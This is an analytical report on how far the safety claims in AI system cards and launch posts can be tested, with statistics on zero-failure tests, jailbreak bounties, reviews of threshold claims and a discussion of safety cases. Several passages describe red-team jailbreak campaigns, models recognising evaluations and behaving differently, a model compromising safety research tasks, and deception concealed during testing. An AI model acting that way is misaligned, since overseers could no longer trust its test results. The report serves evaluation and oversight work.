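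When testers get early access to a model, they find some weaknesses before release, and the public may never learn of them. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its work with OpenAI on GPT-5 had led to fixes. Repairing a weakness before launch is good for users, but it makes the record harder to interpret because no contradiction appears. Developers also correct their own claims before anyone else challenges them. According to the changelog of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI corrected its results on several tests, including one on self-harm, five days after publication.

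Testers define "universal jailbreak" differently, which affects which cases count. FAR.AI required an attack to work on more than 75% of the requests in one subject, while Anthropic's January 2026 bounty required it to work on all eight requests. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use the model "as if its safeguards were not present", but gave no numerical threshold. An attack that worked on 80% of requests would contradict a claim of "no universal jailbreak" under FAR.AI's definition but not under the bounty's.

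For a fairer sample, researchers could take every model that a fixed list of developers released in a given year, including any without a model card, instead of starting from known failures. On launch day, before anyone knew the results of later tests, they would copy every safety claim from the card and the announcement. They would then run the same tests on every model after, say, 7, 30 and 180 days, and record which claims the tests contradicted and which they didn't.

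*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applied one set of tests, including known jailbreaks and prompts in 18 languages, to seven models from several companies. It selected the models for their capability, variety and wide use, not because they had failed. But it did not evaluate what developers had claimed about them. The public collection of test results behind *Evaluation Cards* is also incomplete, and its authors expect the missing results to differ systematically from those it has.

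Collecting the claims would be slow. Khuu and colleagues needed two annotators, a third expert and about ten hours of meetings to agree on the claims in one card. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers who publish such claims attach a list of them, with the scope of each and the material needed to check it. If developers did the same for their system cards, much of that work would be unnecessary.

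About 100 independent claims would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But claims from the same model card tend to hold or fail together, so researchers would need several hundred, spread over dozens of models.

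## Which kinds of claim can be tested and which have held up

### What a test with no failures shows

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. The model might refuse every request of that kind, or it might fail too rarely for 150 requests to catch it. If it fails on a share p of requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

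(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a test finds no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 150 refusals out of 150, the limit is 3/150, or 2% (1.98% without the approximation). A model that failed on average once in every 50 requests would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

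The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so 63% could be too high or too low for any particular attacker. Someone who resends a failed prompt with small changes will usually fail again, so 100 near-copies may amount to only a few independent attempts. Someone who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed, and can reuse whatever finally works. The company may also suspend the account partway through.

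Test prompts have the same problem because researchers often write families of them from one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction to safety tests, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 150 prompts count as about 44 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 2% to nearly 7%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate.

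Developers seldom publish enough to make even this calculation. Kaur looked at nine of their documents and found only one harm rate with an exact count of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic, which sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts. For 4 of the prompts, graders rated at least one response as more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% range of 0.3% to 3.1% of prompts. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate for single responses, which are what users receive.

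### How far a clean test should change a reader's mind

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, asks how well such a test separates an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the model is unacceptable divided by the probability if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

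Suppose the worse model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and the better one to 0.05%. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, the worse model would give no harmful answers 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time. The ratio is 0.59/0.77, or 0.77. A reader who began with even odds and then saw a clean result would still think there was a 44% chance that the model was the worse one.

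The same test is much more useful for common failures. If the two failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold, from even to 1:10 (a probability of about 9%). The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed when the better model fails half as often as the worse one.

| Worse model's harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
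|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

For a developer that can run at most 100,000 prompts, Kaur puts the boundary at about 1 in 72,000. If the harm is rarer than that, a clean result can't even halve the odds. Nobody has measured the rate for help with biological weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that it is this rare. If it is, more prompts won't settle the matter and the developer needs another kind of evidence. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers would make failures more common and easier to study, but the claim would then be about borderline answers.

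A single failure can also mislead. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five. A screenshot of one bad answer is therefore weak evidence against a claimed rate. It does prove that the model can produce such an answer, a possibility that no test without failures can rule out.

Skilled attackers can provide far more evidence per test than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. A campaign that would succeed against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence about which kind a model is. If the rates were 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns would lower the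 odds less than one failure of the first campaign.

UK AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by December 2025. To compare how well systems are protected, the time needed to find a jailbreak is therefore more useful than whether one was found.

An attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. Anthropic's first bounty therefore had at most 183 trials, one for each active participant, even though participants spent thousands of hours on it. None of them found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 1.6% of similar participants finding one with similar effort. In the public demonstration, which used a different version of the classifiers, one of 339 participants found one.

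All of this depends on demanding assumptions: the trials are independent, the scoring rule is fixed and accurate, the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and the prompts resemble what people will send. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages and found that the harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the user messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the harmful prompts represent what attackers send.

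The harm rates and campaign success rates in Kaur's examples are also assumptions. A developer could estimate how often its red team succeeds against an unsafe model by testing the team on one with a known weakness. Estimating how often the team succeeds against a safe model is harder, because someone first has to decide which models are safe.

### A verdict on each format

| Format | What an outsider would have to show | Record |
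|---|---|---|
| Absolute | One failure within the claim's scope | None survived a test that could have refuted it |
| Comparative | The other model doing better in a fair test | A few specific ones survived; many were too vague to test |
| Rate | A clearly worse figure on the same test | Two of nine image defences survived; outsiders can rarely rerun developers' tests |
| Search | That the testers found something, or searched for less time | All stand as worded, but they were poor predictors of later searches |
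| Threshold | That the model has the ability in question | None refuted; one in serious doubt |
| Cost | A cheaper break | No contradicted case, and hardly any claims to test |
| Certified | A failure inside the certified limit | The proof for image classifiers has held |

An absolute claim is easy to refute if the developer defines its terms, but no finite number of tests can confirm it. The refutation holds whether or not the model recognised the test, because a model that explains how to make a nerve agent during an evaluation has shown that it can. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes findings that a model can do something as unaffected by evaluation awareness. IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias was specific enough for NIST's figures to count against it, while "safe for general use" is so vague that almost no result could refute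 it.

Comparative claims need larger tests than developers or critics usually run. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect that improvement only 23% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a comparative claim that outsiders could test. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier public models was tested on 7,826 requests, a large enough sample, and Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5 held up under neutral instructions but failed under adversarial ones.

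Rate claims are the most informative kind when the developer publishes the test. Athalye and colleagues could check the claims made for nine image defences because the developers had published their tests. They refuted most of the claims and failed to refute two. Language-model developers usually withhold part of the test. In their proposal for the NeurIPS conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues write that an outsider checking a claim such as "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" would need the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. They find that developers often leave out the prompts, the instructions to human raters, or the reason for the chosen cut-off.

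A correct rate can also mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention a test. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can partly estimate how often this happens. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems in a standard coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

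Search claims almost never turn out to be false, because they describe work the developer has already done. They are better judged by how well they predict what the next group of attackers will find. Anthropic's February 2025 claim predicted this poorly, while its claim about Fable 5 has done better so far. Anthropic's January 2026 search was more informative in one respect, because participants in the same bounty had found four universal jailbreaks in an earlier design, which showed that they could find one when it was there. Kaur recommends checking red teams in this way.

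Threshold claims come in two forms that should be judged separately. One form, "We cannot rule out that the model has reached this level", describes the developer's own uncertainty. Refuting it would require proving that the model lacks the ability, which is rarely possible, so the lack of a refutation proves very little. The claim is still useful when it commits the developer to something, as when Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

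The claim that "the model does not reach this level" carries more risk for the developer, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that such a claim can be right but poorly supported. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from research automated by Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

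The August report was a closer case. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A claim that close to the threshold is almost as likely to be wrong as right, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close it was.

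Evaluation awareness can make a threshold claim false even when the measured rate is under the limit. Suppose a developer accepts deception in up to 10% of cases and measures 5%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, well over the limit. Deception is the behaviour most exposed to this error, since a deceptive model has a reason to hide it.

Behavioural tests may never be enough to verify some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept such tests as evidence that a model has an ability or withstands a specified attack, but not as proof that it has no hidden aims. A model that conceals its aims during testing produces the same results as one that has none. They recommend also examining the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, a simple detector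 that did this caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but it needed access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom get.

Cost claims suit language models better than most formats because developers can make them without pretending that a break is impossible. A tester can refute one by breaking the system for less, and the claim remains meaningful after the first jailbreak appears. Outsiders have produced the main examples, such as FAR.AI's estimate that a random search would cost more than $14,000 per universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But a cost claim can quickly become false if someone publishes a technique that others can copy.

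Certified claims have held up best, but they are also the narrowest. The smoothing formula guarantees that an image's label will stay the same only if changes to the image are below a calculated size, and there is no comparable guarantee against jailbreaks.

A claim that still stands hasn't necessarily passed a test:

| Claim | Why it still stands |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the two surviving image defences | Athalye and colleagues attacked both and couldn't lower the figures |
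| Fable 5 resists jailbreaks better than earlier public Claude models | Franco tested it against Opus 4.8, which did worse |
| Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time | No outsider has published figures from a repeat of the test |
| A bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | It describes a finished search that nobody disputes |
| GPT-5 "advances the frontier on safety" | It has no measure, so no result could refute it |

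Readers have some reason to trust the claims in the top two rows. They could have reason to trust the 99% claim too if Anthropic let someone repeat the test and publish the figures.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In June 2026 the Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without testing the models, comparing the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or unpublished methods, and others needed very large computing budgets or settings that customers couldn't select.

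Simula also objected that Anthropic had disclosed declines in Mythos 5's safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card includes a UK AISI finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. The card also reports weaker resistance to prompt injection and worse handling of self-harm. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The "seven times" figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, as is OpenAI's "82% less likely" for GPT-4.

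Anthropic stated on the launch page that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, citing its own automated assessment. The public couldn't repeat that assessment because only vetted users had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned, but testing Fable 5 instead was an imperfect substitute because its classifiers would redirect some of the most revealing requests to Opus 4.8.

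Those handovers also complicated ordinary testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators searching through logs to find which model had answered each question. Some counted a blocked request as a failure, while others accepted the older model's answer, and Fable 5's ranking depended on which method they used. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

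Version changes also complicate testing. Simula criticised a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic updated the card to describe a different safeguard for work on developing language models, which passes requests to an Opus model. This appears to be the measure Simula meant, though Simula's summary doesn't mention the change. The next day, Anthropic suspended both models, so nobody outside the company could test any version for almost three weeks.

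Anthropic's claims could still be true, and Simula rated Anthropic's card above those of OpenAI and Google on comparisons with competitors and on disclosing when test questions had leaked into training data. But a claim that can't be checked rests only on the company's word, so it deserves less credit than one that has survived testing.

### Evaluation cards, confidential review and safety cases

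An evaluation card is a standard public record of how someone obtained a test score. *Evaluation Cards* describes a system that collects published results and flags whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports are comparable. The system has been applied to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models, and it shows that readers usually have little information for judging a score. At least one basic setting is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure it covers, and only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

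Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers had supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them. The cards would help most with rate and comparative claims, because a missing setting would be visible next to the score. They can't reveal prompts that a developer keeps secret, or show whether a test was any good, since a developer could fill in every field for a useless test.

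Some secrecy is reasonable, so Vishwarupe and colleagues' NeurIPS proposal would tie the strength of a claim to who can see the evidence. Researchers who publish everything needed to repeat a test could make a full empirical claim. Those who show sensitive material only to approved reviewers could make a strong but qualified one. Those who can't show the material even in confidence could describe their work but could not cite it as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold. The rule would cover only papers at one conference, so it would not limit what companies claim in system cards.

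METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' overall conclusions and a table of which important evidence they could and could not discuss. Without METR's access to confidential evidence, the public would not have learned that the August claim was borderline. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

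A safety case goes further than a list of test results. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, a method that the British nuclear industry adopted in 1965. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant. Three of the six researchers worked at UK AISI. Their main claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a stated limit. They divide it into smaller claims that a critic can attack separately, including these:

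- The test requests represent what a real attacker would ask.
- The released safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones.
- The red teamers are more capable than the novices the safeguards are meant to stop.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
- The developer can correct a rising risk within a month.

The evidence measures how much effort it takes to get harmful answers from the model. Each red teamer's work produces a curve of hours spent against harmful requests answered, with extra hours added whenever the company would have banned the account. The developer then combines these curves with experts' estimates of how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed. It repeats the tests after release and restricts the product if the estimated risk approaches the limit.

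The argument is weakest where it estimates harm from hours of red teaming, because that estimate relies on experts' guesses about people who mostly don't exist yet. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk".

Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduce hazards throughout design, not because the finished planes didn't crash in testing. AI safety cases mostly begin once the model exists. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision someone has already made.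 Clymer and colleagues answer part of this criticism by continuing to test after release, but their example barely covers how the developer trained the model or whether the developer should have trained it.

A safety case helps readers judge a claim mainly by putting the assumptions behind it in writing. If one assumption is that the red teamers were at least as skilled as real attackers, an outsider can weaken the argument by showing that they were less skilled, even without breaking the model.

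### An absolute claim in testable form

Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". A testable version would be longer and would cover much less. Here is one for biological weapons, with invented figures:

> Between 1 and 30 May, 60 experienced testers attacked the release version of the model through the public interface, with every classifier running. Each worked alone for up to 40 hours. To succeed, a tester had to use one technique to get answers to at least six of eight questions about biological weapons, in at least half the detail that the model gives without safeguards. None succeeded, while 12 of 20 testers succeeded under the same rules against an older system with a known weakness. We estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar testers would succeed in 40 hours. This estimate does not cover other harms, later versions, or attackers who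 can see the classifiers' decisions. An independent laboratory holds the questions and full records.

The 5% comes from the rule of three, which here counts each of the 60 testers as one trial, rather than each of their 2,400 hours. The result for the older system shows that such testers can find a weakness when there is one. The search would also be feasible, since Anthropic's first bounty took an estimated 4,720 hours.

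This claim allows for a few successes, so one jailbreak on launch day would not refute it. The laboratory could test it by repeating the search with another 60 testers of similar skill. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of eight or more succeeding would be only about 1%, so that result would be good reason to withdraw the claim.
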